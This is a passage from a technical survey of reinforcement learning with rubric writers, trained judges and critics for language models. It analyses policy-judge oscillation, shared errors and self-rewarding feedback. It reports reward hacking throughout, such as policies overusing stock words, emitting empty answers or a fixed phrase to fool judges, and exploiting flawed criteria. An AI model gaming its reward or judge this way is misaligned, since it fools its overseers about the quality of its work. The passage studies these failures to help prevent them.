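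| Tian, 4 billion | GPT-5.4 | Video scripts, GPT-5.4 | 71.98 | 75.80 |
| Chen, 8 billion | Qwen3-8B | Eight benchmarks, mostly answer keys | 70.1 | 73.0 |

Ding and colleagues report the largest gain, but they ran each experiment only once. HealthBench tests medical advice, while FollowBench tests whether a model follows every constraint in an instruction. The smaller policy scored 47.76 on FollowBench before training, 32.50 after training with fixed criteria, and 53.92 after training with changing criteria. The policy trained on fixed criteria may have become too specialised in satisfying medical checklists.

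Changing the criteria isn't enough by itself to improve results. When Guan and colleagues used a separate, untrained model to write new criteria, the averages were 53.19 and 59.07, almost the same as with fixed criteria. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier criteria-changing methods for use on video scripts, and both did worse than fixed criteria.

The size of the gain also depends on which fixed criteria serve as the baseline. For scripts, one fixed rubric per video type scored 72.81, better than fixed rubrics tailored to each request. Against this stronger baseline, Tian's best scheme gained 3.0 points instead of 3.8. Chen's lead shrank from 2.9 points to 2.0 when GPT-4.1 wrote the fixed criteria, and part of that lead is uncertain because the baseline scores come from earlier reports.

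### Which parts the gains depend on

Guan and colleagues removed one component at a time from the training of their medical policy. The full scheme scored 45.13 on HealthBench. Without the reward for separating answers, the score fell to 38.92, within 0.03 points of the score with fixed criteria. The other versions kept part of the gain over fixed criteria.

The results were less encouraging on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark. The full scheme scored 53.75 and the fixed criteria scored 52.95, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. All the reduced versions scored below the fixed criteria, at 47.81 to 52.41, so the small gain depended on every component.

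For Ding's smaller model, five reduced versions of the method scored between 29.14 and 34.45 on HealthBench Hard. One version kept the criteria writer frozen and still scored higher than training with the experts' fixed criteria. Some of the 8.9-point gain therefore came from using criteria written by the policy's own base model, and the rest came from training the writer.

Tian and colleagues compared criteria that reward a desired quality with criteria that penalise a flaw found in the current scripts. Using penalties gained 3.82 points, using rewards gained 1.98, and using a mixture gained 2.65. Replacing a criterion also restored a difference between scripts more often with penalties (78.2% of replacements) than with rewards (67.5%). This is probably because a flaw found in one script is often absent from another, whereas a desired quality may be missing from all eight.

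In Chen's scheme, letting every group update the policy lowered the average from 73.0 to 70.8. Most of this drop presumably came from groups with tiny score differences, which GRPO magnifies. Shorter phases or a lower target for discarding groups also lowered the average, to 71.4, almost the same as the 71.3 that an earlier scheme achieved by alternating at fixed intervals.

### Separation without quality

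If the replacement criterion in the insulin example had rewarded bullet points instead of storage times, and only A and B had used them, the four advantages would have been the same. Rewarding the criterion writer for separating answers therefore does not favor the useful criterion.

The writer's reward for separating answers may not even depend on which answers score higher. Suppose every answer meets a criterion worth 8 points and half of them also meet one worth 6. Under Ding's formula, the standard deviation of the scores is 3/14, or 0.21. If the writer mistakenly subtracts 6 points for the second criterion, the standard deviation rises to 3/8, or 0.38, because only positive points count in the denominator. The writer therefore gets a larger reward for separation when the sign is wrong.

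A criteria writer can mistakenly penalize good advice. For a question about urgent signs of throat swelling, the one in Ding and colleagues' work subtracted 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and 7 for listing specific medical signs. Comparing its criteria with experts' criteria should discourage this, as should rewarding it for improving answers, because Ding and colleagues measure the improvement with the experts' criteria.

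Another version had neither link to the experts. Its writer earned reward when revised answers scored higher on the writer's own criteria, which it could achieve by requiring anything easy to add, such as a closing summary. The policy still reached 34.00 on HealthBench Hard. But on RaR-Medicine, a medical benchmark with different criteria, it fell from 56.04 before training to 41.70, while the version with the expert links reached 60.50. Fixed expert criteria led to a similar drop, to 42.16, so the missing links may not be the only cause.

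Guan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a writer drifts toward bad criteria. Their scheme has a frozen copy of the starting model check each new criterion for factual errors, irrelevant demands and repetition. Three annotators then reviewed the criteria in the pools for 20 medical questions, with and without this check:

| Invalid criteria in the pool | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
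| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the check | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without the check | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

Without the check, the writer still earned rewards for separating answers and for agreement between sets of criteria. Agreement offers little protection because the same model writes all the sets. By the end, 30 of the 192 criteria contained factual errors and 10 rewarded unnecessary length.

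The policy trained without the check still scored 43.13 on HealthBench, well above the 38.89 from fixed criteria, but on LLMEval-Med it scored 47.81, below the untrained model's 49.25. A policy can therefore improve a lot on one benchmark even when more than a third of the criteria in the pool are invalid. The check itself agreed with the annotators on only 78.5% of criteria, and it may miss medical errors that the starting model would also make.

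Chen and colleagues penalise new criteria that reverse the old criteria's ranking of two answers. But the old criteria had barely separated the answers in the group, and no outside label confirms their ranking. If all eight scores are equal, a tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, although gaps below 0.025 made up only about 5% of cases.

The old gaps may also be partly noise. Only 12% of the writer's rewards reached either limit of the formula, so most new sets of criteria separated the two answers by less than the old criteria had, or by less than 0.05. This is expected when the two answers were picked for having the highest and lowest of eight noisy scores.

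In Tian's scheme, GPT-5.4 writes the criteria and isn't trained, so it has no reward to exploit. In one example, eight ghost stories all contained the elements the user requested. The replacement criterion required the ending to explain the earlier events, and a story that revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure got no points because it left the supernatural events unexplained. This is a difference in quality, but the scheme relies on a stronger model to find it.

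Human preferences can be used to determine which answer the criteria should score higher. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a criteria writer on 2,800 pairs of replies from emotional-support conversations. The writer earned more reward when its criteria scored the reply that annotators preferred above the other one, and less when they scored it below. Rubric-ARM, which trains a criteria writer and a judge in turn, also uses preference labels.

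Huang and colleagues then froze the criteria writer while the policy trained. The writer's criteria still change from one turn of a conversation to the next, for example from comforting a user to helping with a plan. But they don't adapt as the policy changes, so human labels can't correct an exploit that the policy learns later.

### How independent the final scores are

Ding and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 both to judge outputs during training and to score HealthBench Hard, so a policy that learned to exploit that judge would also do well on the test. The policy trained on fixed criteria had the same opportunity, so the difference between the two policies' scores is more credible than either score alone.

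The evaluator in Guan's main tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from a different model family than the training judge and the policy. Human annotators also compared answers to 50 medical questions, preferring Guan's policy 21 times and a policy whose criteria writer was not trained 14 times, with 15 ties. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the annotators did not compare Guan's policy with one trained on fixed criteria.

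Tian's main evaluator, GPT-5.4, also wrote the training criteria, so the policy may have learned GPT-5.4's particular preferences. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts from the policy trained with changing criteria. Five computer science students then rated 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy wrote which. A majority preferred the script from the changing-criteria policy in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed-criteria policy in 13. Professional screenwriters might have judged differently, but none of the other three schemes has human evidence this strong for an advantage over fixed criteria.

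Chen's benchmarks mostly use answer keys or program tests, which don't depend on the training judge. They show that the policy improved at mathematics, programming and factual questions, but not that it gives better advice or writes better essays.

Testing the criteria on pairs of answers can't replace testing the policy. On RewardBench 2, which measures how well a judge picks the best answer, a conventional reward model scored 86.4 and Chen's criteria scored 49.2. But the policy trained with the reward model averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, almost 10 points below Chen's policy.

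The size of a measured gain can vary even among independent evaluators. Huang and colleagues replaced the reward in an existing training method with their changing criteria and tested the policy on EMPA, a benchmark for empathy. The score rose from 26 to 96 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as evaluator and from 15 to 84 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 19 to 38 with GPT-5.5.

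## Why do policy and judge sometimes chase each other or oscillate?

New criteria or labels for the judge change which answers earn reward. The policy adapts, and its new answers become the judge's next training data. This feedback loop can settle, cycle or diverge. A model with only two variables can produce all three outcomes, though it is an illustration and its constants don't come from any training run.

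### One judge and one exploitable feature

Suppose a judge trains to tell the policy's answers from an expert's, and length is the only feature it can use. Let $p$ be how much longer the policy's answers are than the expert's, and let $w$ be the reward that the judge gives for extra length. Either can be negative. They change over time as follows:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,w - k\,p \qquad\qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -b\,p - c\,w$$

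The constant $a$ sets how fast the policy moves toward whatever earns reward, and $b$ sets how fast the judge learns to penalize features that identify the policy's outputs. The terms with $k$ and $c$ pull both variables back toward zero. A KL penalty does this for the policy, and old training examples can do it for the judge.

Suppose $k = c = 0$, the policy's answers start at the right length, and the judge rewards length. The answers get longer, which distinguishes them from the expert's, so $w$ falls. The answers are longest when $w$ reaches zero, so $w$ keeps falling and the judge starts to penalise length. The answers then shrink. The penalty is strongest when they match the expert's length, so they keep shrinking and become too short. The same process then happens in reverse, and the pair returns to its starting point after a time of $2\pi/\sqrt{ab}$. The cycle repeats forever because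 $b\,p^2 + a\,w^2$ stays constant.

With some pull-back, the pair spirals inward instead. If $a = b = 1$ and $k = c = 0.1$, the swings shrink by about half each cycle.

Training happens in discrete steps, which makes the pair less stable. Suppose both models take a step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, each responding to the other's last position. While the pair is circling, every step multiplies the square of the swing's size by

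$$1 - \eta\,(k + c) + \eta^2\,(kc + ab)$$

The swings grow if this exceeds 1, which happens when $\eta\,(kc + ab) > k + c$. For the constants above, the limit is $\eta = 0.2/1.01 \approx 0.198$. Without pull-back, the swings grow at any step size.

If the models instead take turns, the judge responds to the policy's new position. Without pull-back, the swings then stay bounded as long as $\eta^2 ab$ is below 4.

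| Pull-back ($k = c$), with $a = b = 1$ | Steps | Step size | Swings over one cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Simultaneous | 0.1 | Grow by 37% |
| 0 | Alternating | 0.1 | Stay the same size |
| 0.1 | Simultaneous | 0.1 | Shrink by 27% |
| 0.1 | Simultaneous | 0.3 | Grow by 38% |

### Where the judge's labels come in

The cycle depends on the term $-b\,p$, which comes from the kind of label the judge trains on. Training on labels that record who wrote each answer keeps lowering $w$ while the policy's answers are too long, even after $w$ is negative.

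Labels about quality don't do this. Take two equally good answers that differ in length by $\Delta$, and a labeller who doesn't care about length. A Bradley–Terry judge predicts that the labeller will choose the longer one with probability $\sigma(w\Delta)$, but the labeller chooses it half the time. On average, training moves $w$ in proportion to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \sigma(w\Delta)\right)\Delta \approx -\tfrac{1}{4}\,w\,\Delta^2$$

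This pulls $w$ back and does not depend on $p$, so $w$ moves to its correct value of zero and stops there. Training a judge on accurate human comparisons therefore doesn't inherently cause oscillation, but the judge could still oscillate if it forgets what it learned from earlier comparisons. If every recent answer has the same length, $\Delta$ is zero and the new labels give no information about $w$, which can then drift until long answers score higher again. Keeping old comparisons in the training data prevents this.

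Now change the sign, so that the judge learns to like whatever the policy does:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = +b\,p - c\,w$$

A judge that trains on its own verdicts, or on the policy's answers as examples of good ones, can behave this way. The pair no longer cycles, and any shared preference for length fades if $ab$ is less than $kc$ or grows without limit if $ab$ is greater. When it grows, the direction of even a tiny initial preference determines whether answers keep getting longer or shorter. With the same constants as before, $ab$ is 1 and $kc$ is 0.01, so the pull-back that damped the oscillation is too weak to stop this growth. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a possible case, in which a model acting as both policy and judge approved more of its own answers in three of five runs without getting more of them right.

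The model has no noise and no true score, so it can't show whether a swing does any harm. It also assumes that the policy's push shrinks along with $w$. GRPO magnifies small score differences, so under GRPO the push wouldn't shrink this way, and the policy and judge would jitter around zero instead of settling. Most importantly, the model has only one feature, so it can't reproduce chasing.

### A critic that looks for the expert's answer

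Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a judge much like the one in the model. Their method, RARO, needs only questions with expert answers. A single language model acts as both policy and critic. The critic reads the policy's answer next to the expert's, reasons in text, then labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

On mathematics problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakenly picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The critic therefore expects a higher reward from a tie when it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess once the policy matched the expert, and the policy would be training on random rewards. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie in roughly 70% of comparisons.

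RARO updates both roles in the same step, which in the two-variable model leads to divergence unless something pulls the pair back. Its KL penalty is weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. The stronger restraint is probably the *replay buffer*, a store of all the policy's past answers. Half of the critic's comparisons come from this store and half from the current batch. If the store contains some answers that were too long and others that were too short, the critic can no longer use length to identify the policy's answer, so it is less likely to swing from one extreme to the other. Wiliński and colleagues use a similar mixture when they refit their discriminator, giving equal total weight to the initial data and to recent answers.

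RARO scored higher than fine-tuning on the expert answers, but lower than reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 54.4% with RARO, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning and 57.7% with the checker. On the harder problems of DeepMath, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 57.5% with RARO, compared with 42.3% for fine-tuning and 66.2% with the checker. These scores come from checked answers, so the policy didn't get them by fooling the critic.

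Cai and colleagues then removed one component at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Fine-tuning scored 35.7% in this setting.

| Version | Accuracy | What happened during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 41.3% | Rewards stayed stable |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4% | Not described |
| No tie option | 38.6% | Not described |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied widely |
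| Critic doesn't reason before choosing | 35.9% | The critic always declared a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward oscillated after about 300 steps, then the critic defaulted to ties |

Resampling the test problems gives each score a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so the drops from separating the models and removing the tie option could be due to chance. The other three drops are less likely to be. Cai and colleagues report scores from the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, so the last row probably doesn't show the full damage from the collapse.

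A critic that can't exceed 55% accuracy gets the most reward by always declaring a tie. The policy then stops learning because it gets a reward of 0.6 for every answer, which is a case of advantage collapse.

The run without a replay buffer is the closest published case to an oscillating policy and judge. Cai and colleagues write that the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. They compare this to generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a discriminator, where such forgetting is a known problem. Their evidence is a curve of the critic's reward. They don't list the tricks or show that any came back, so the cycle is a plausible explanation of the curve that they didn't observe directly.

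The replay buffer didn't stabilise every task. When Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write poems, the rewards of both the policy and the judge oscillated, even with all the components in place. The validation reward also oscillated but rose overall. GPT-5 preferred the final model's poem to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned model. The researchers leave open whether the oscillations were harmful or came from the task, since many styles of poem can be equally good.

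A policy can get worse during adversarial training for reasons other than the contest between the models. On Countdown, a policy with 3 billion parameters improved under RARO and then got worse. The same model also got worse when it trained on rewards from the checking program, where there was no critic to exploit.

### A critic that has to find a real mistake

The critic in *RLAC* (2025) names one thing it expects to be wrong with an answer, and a validator separate from both models checks whether it is wrong. For a biography, the critic might pick out a date of birth, which an automatic fact checker compares with Wikipedia. For a program, it proposes a test case. If the mistake is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

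This rule should prevent the overshoot that drives the cycle in the two-variable model. RARO's critic can be rewarded for penalizing any feature that identifies the policy, whether or not the feature is a fault. In *RLAC*, the critic isn't rewarded for objecting to a correct date, so once the policy stops making a kind of mistake, the critic is no longer rewarded for looking for it.

*RLAC* compares a trained critic with a frozen one, and with a critic whose validator returned random verdicts. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote biographies of eight sentences:

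| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The gain disappeared when the verdicts were random, so the policy's improvement depends on the outside check and not just on having an opponent.

When the critic was frozen, the policy's biographies had a slightly higher share of correct facts, because the policy wrote fewer facts. *RLAC* treats this gain as superficial, although a reader who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer those biographies.

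The critics differed more clearly. By the end of training, about 19% of the frozen critic's objections were to facts that were actually wrong, compared with about 40% of the trained critic's. In the final test, roughly 18% of the facts in both policies' biographies were wrong. If that also held for the biographies in training, the frozen critic had become about as accurate as picking facts at random, while the trained critic was still more than twice as accurate as that.

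On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. *RLAC* reports that the frozen critic's tests became minor variations of earlier ones, which the policy could pass without fixing its bugs. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the policy's final score was 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of only two problems.

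When the critic was trained in a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts first fell from 65.3% to 64.1%, because the critic's early objections were often trivial or mistaken. The share then rose to 88.9%. The dip happened only once, while the critic was learning its task, so it wasn't an oscillation.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) also pairs a policy with a language model as its discriminator. The discriminator is instructed to assess a piece of reasoning, answer yes or no on its quality, and explain briefly. The instructions don't mention an expert answer to compare it with. In RARO, judging answers without a comparison made the policy's reward much noisier, although RARO's discriminator was trying to identify the expert's answer rather than assess quality.

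### Twenty penalties in 200 steps

Length is one of many features that a real policy can exploit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, recorded what happened as they closed one exploit after another. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model frozen and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of active penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

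Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the answers that the reward model scores highly, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller language model then checks every new answer against the active penalties. A penalty stays active until a step in which no sampled answer triggers it. The large model writes the penalties in the background, without pausing training.

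Baldo and colleagues tested this on clinical counselling and short stories. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences, and the one for stories from readers' preferences. They used two outside benchmarks to estimate the true score:

| Task and benchmark | Reward model alone, best and final | With penalties, best and final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling, MindEval (1 to 6) | 3.69, then 3.37 | 3.92, then 3.80 |
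| Stories, EQ-Bench (0 to 100) | 58.9, then 54.8 | 62.1, then 60.5 |

Without penalties, the policies came to overuse certain words. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew at the same rate until a penalty covered it, and then it declined.

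Baldo and colleagues write that Dynalize stops the decline in quality, but their figures show a slower decline, since both scores end below their best values. Some of that gap is expected, because the best of many noisy checkpoints usually looks better than it is.

The language model that wrote the penalties also scored the benchmark and played the patient in MindEval. When two other language models rated the same counselling conversations, Dynalize led by similar or larger margins. It gained 1.14 points on the part of MindEval that marks down repeated phrases and formulaic replies, and 0.19 to 0.35 points on each of the other four parts. Many of the penalties target the same habits, so the total score may overstate how much the counselling improved.

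The 20 counselling penalties look like a record of a chase. At step 25, Dynalize penalised unrequested explanations of the science behind an exercise. It later added penalties for explaining the clinical reasons for a tool (step 57), giving short lectures on symptoms (step 102), explaining why a technique works (step 162) and telling explanatory stories before a proposal (step 177). The policy may have kept finding versions of the habit that the existing penalties didn't cover. Or the habit may never have gone away, and the language model that writes the penalties may have kept describing it in new words, despite a filter meant to reject duplicates.

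The true score held up reasonably well throughout, so the chase was at least somewhat productive. The policy also largely avoided returning to its earlier behaviors. At the end of training, Baldo and colleagues checked new replies against all 20 penalties, including the retired ones. Replies from the policy trained with Dynalize triggered fewer than two on average, compared with more than four for the policy trained on the reward model alone.

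One habit, writing overly long stories, does seem to have come back. In the story task, Dynalize introduced a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45, so it must have dropped the penalty in between. This fits the two-variable model's account of forgetting, in which the penalty disappears once length stops being a problem, and the policy can then make its stories longer again without being penalized. But this is a single case, and the wording of the penalty also changed, with more emphasis on repeated endings the second time.

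### What happened when the reward model was retrained

Penalties compensate for the reward model's errors without changing the model. Baldo and colleagues also tried to remove the errors. They built about 15,000 pairs from answers written during training. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter, while the other triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original pairs, retrained the counselling reward model, froze it, and trained a new policy against it.

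The new policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. The reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, which suggests that the extra pairs did not harm its general judgement. But the test set did not reveal the exploits, just as VerifyBench did not reveal the exploits against Cooper's frozen judge.

Baldo and colleagues then ran Dynalize with the retrained reward model and found 15 penalties. At least seven closely match penalties from the first list, including those for restating the patient's words before a question and for explaining clinical reasons at length. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists under the same name. The overlap therefore seems larger than the researchers suggest when they describe the new penalties as mostly different from the earlier ones. Retraining failed to stop the policy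 from finding some new exploits, and the policy could still use several of the old ones.

Two of the new exploits that Dynalize penalised were replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", and brief sign-offs with little content. Many penalties in the first list were for overlong replies, so the answers marked as worse in the new pairs were probably longer on average. If so, the reward model may have learned to favour short replies in general, and the policy then exploited that. That would be an overshoot, with $w$ moving from positive to negative. A second retraining on the curt replies might have brought the long ones back, but Baldo and colleagues retrained only once.

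Unusually, the pairs' labels also came from the old reward model's scores and the penalties, both of which can be wrong, rather than from a psychologist comparing the two answers. The experiment is good evidence that retraining a reward model once on known exploits doesn't make it safe to freeze again. It is much weaker evidence against retraining repeatedly on fresh human comparisons, which improved the results in each of Wolf and colleagues' simulated rounds when the policy restarted every time.

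### Has anyone measured a true cycle?

None of these studies demonstrates a true cycle in the training of a language model. They show unstable rewards, judges that become less accurate as the policy changes, and exploits that change during training. A reward curve can swing for many reasons, even if the policy and judge never return to earlier states.

The most direct test for cycling is to save copies of both models during training and pair every saved policy with every saved judge. In a true cycle, a judge from one full cycle ago would suit the current policy about as well as the current judge does, and a judge from half a cycle ago would suit it badly. If both models are simply improving, later copies should tend to do better whichever copy they are paired with.

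*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a solver and an auditor. It pairs eight saved solvers with eight saved auditors, from the start of training to iteration 79, and scores each of the 64 pairs on 200 tasks. Averaged over the solvers, the auditors' validation score rose quickly to 0.197 at iteration 22, then fluctuated and ended at 0.173. The best pair combined the final solver with the auditor from iteration 22.

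These results suggest that the solver kept improving while the auditor stopped improving fairly early. Solvers and auditors also still worked well together when they came from moderately different stages of training, which would be surprising if each had adapted to the other's latest tricks. However, the saved copies were about 11 iterations apart, so the test could miss a cycle shorter than about 22 iterations. The test also measures how well each pair performs together, which may not show whether old exploits work again.

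RARO without its replay buffer would be the best candidate for the same test. If Cai and colleagues' explanation is right, critics saved before the oscillation began should detect some of the tricks that later critics miss. Reading the policy's answers at successive peaks would show whether the same tricks return.

The two-variable model also predicts that the policy will use a feature most when the judge's reward for it passes through zero, a quarter of a cycle after that reward peaks. Testing this requires a judge whose preferences can be expressed as numbers. The discriminator that Wiliński and colleagues refit during training would work, because it has only 44 coefficients and a constant. A critic that reasons in text is harder to track. Cai and colleagues note that theirs may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that its written explanations don't reduce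 to a stable set of criteria.

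## When do policy and judge settle on shared errors?

A policy and its judge can come to share a mistake, which further training then strengthens. How often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones determine whether a run moves toward such a mistake or away from it.

### The two pass rates

Suppose the judge passes right answers to a question at rate $T$ and wrong answers at rate $F$, and a pass earns a reward of 1. If a share $s$ of the policy's answers are right, the average reward is $sT + (1-s)F$, so a right answer earns $(1-s)(T-F)$ more than average. Training makes answers more common in proportion to how far they beat the average, which gives, up to a learning rate,

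$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s(1-s)(T-F)$$

Accuracy rises as long as the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge passes 90% of right answers ($T = 0.9$) and 30% of wrong ones ($F = 0.3$), the difference is 0.6, and the policy takes $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ times as long to improve as it would with a perfect judge.

Now suppose all the policy's remaining wrong answers are of one kind, which the judge passes 95% of the time. $F$ is then 0.95, the difference is −0.05, and accuracy falls. Going from 90% back down to 40% takes twelve times as long as the climb did.

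$F$ is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently writes, so it can change while the judge's weights stay the same. Suppose 40% of the policy's initial answers are right, 59.9% are ordinary wrong answers with a pass rate of 0.3, and 0.1% are exploits with a pass rate of 0.95. Each kind's share grows as $e^{(\text{pass rate})\,t}$, rescaled so the shares add up to 1.

| Time | Right answers | F | Mean reward |
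| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 99.5% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 120 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 180 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Accuracy peaks when $F$ overtakes $T$, just before time 14. It then falls almost to zero while the mean reward rises by only 0.05, so the reward curve would look like that of a successful run that had levelled off. Outside labels could correct the judge, but at time 14 only about one answer in 200 is an exploit, so a random batch of 64 labelled answers has roughly a one-in-four chance of containing at least one.

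A real policy samples only a few answers at a time, so it may never find a rare exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic judges. In one study, *AdvJudge-Zero*, five of ten otherwise identical runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:".

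### What the theory of noisy judges assumes

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition on $T - F$ for GRPO. The equation above describes a version in which a KL penalty limits each step. Plain GRPO squares $s(1-s)$ and divides by the standard deviation of the reward, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

Their analysis treats each question separately and assumes small steps on enough fresh rollouts for chance to average out. Some answers must be right at the start, because training can't amplify an answer that the policy never writes. Most importantly, it assumes that the judge errs at random, passing every wrong answer to a question at the same rate. The example with the exploit drops that assumption. Rad and colleagues note that $T$ and $F$ may drift when policy and judge change together, but leave that case to future work.

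They tested the condition by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. A program ran the tests on each solution, and the researchers then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. These are the results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs:

| T | F | T − F | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.16% |
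| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The sign of $T - F$ predicted the direction every time. The paper's title refers to a stronger prediction, that any judge with a positive $T - F$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. These runs were too short to test it. In theory, the prediction fails if a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because accuracy then settles at a level that depends on $T - F$.

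The two judges with a difference of 0.3 had slightly different results. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but that formula favours the lenient judge, which never fails a right answer and did worse. Their formula for the speed of learning fits the results better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.19 with the stricter judge and 0.44 with the lenient one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with the stricter judge.

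If developers know both rates, they can correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction whose average equals the true reward. (This is a different team from the one that wrote *Escaping the Verifier*.) If $\tilde r$ is the judge's verdict, the standard form of such a correction is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - F}{T - F}$$

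With $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.3$, the corrected reward is 1.17 for a pass and −0.5 for a fail. Once $F$ reaches 0.95, the rewards should be −1 for a pass and 19 for a fail, so in principle even a misleading judge is useful. But a developer who still believes $F$ is 0.3 will keep rewarding the exploit. Remeasuring $F$ requires outside labels on the policy's latest answers. Gupta and Joshi found no test of this kind of correction against errors that the policy can exploit.

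### When the judge shares the policy's weights

If one network is both policy and judge, every policy update also changes the judge, even if nobody trains it to judge. Suppose the policy takes a step of size $\eta$ on an answer $y'$ with advantage $A$. The log-probability that the same network answers "Yes" when asked whether another answer $y$ is correct then changes by about

$$\eta A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)$$

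When one model trains as both policy and judge, policy training also affects its judgement unless the gradients for the two roles are at right angles, and nothing in the training makes them so. True labels can correct any harm to its judgement, but without them the harm remains.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is an early self-rewarding scheme for general instructions. The effect is easiest to calculate for a simpler self-made reward, the log-probability that the policy gives to its own answer. If two answers have probabilities $p$ and $q$, training changes them so that

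$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{q} = \log\frac{p}{q}$$

An initial split of 60% to 40% becomes 95% to 5% after two units of time. If the more common answer is wrong, the right answer's share has fallen to 5%. With a fixed judge, the log-odds would change at a constant rate, but here they change faster as the policy moves because the reward gap widens. The two-variable model shows the same self-reinforcing growth when the judge learns to favour whatever the policy does.

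*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) argues that rewards based on a model's confidence, or on agreement among its answers, all strengthen the preferences it started with. The paper calls this effect *sharpening*. Sharpening helps when the model's most confident answers are mostly right. The analysis covers tasks with checkable answers and leaves out general schemes such as *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, so the result may not carry over to them.

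Separate weights don't prevent this kind of feedback if the labels depend on the policy's progress. *Mutual-Taught* trains its reward model on pairs of answers from an older and a newer version of the policy, and labels the newer one as better. If the newer answer is better in 60% of pairs, 60% of the labels are right and the judge can learn from them. But if the policy has started to exploit the judge and the newer answer is better in only 40%, the labels train the judge to prefer the exploit. The judge's own scores can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because the policy was trained to raise them, so the newer answers score highly in both.

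A test by outside raters could help keep the policy and judge from settling on shared errors if developers ran it before labelling each batch. The early preference data that *Mutual-Taught* mixes in may also help, because its labels don't depend on whether the policy has improved.

### How majority voting ended in a template

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the policy's own majority vote as the judge, without giving it the correct answers. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

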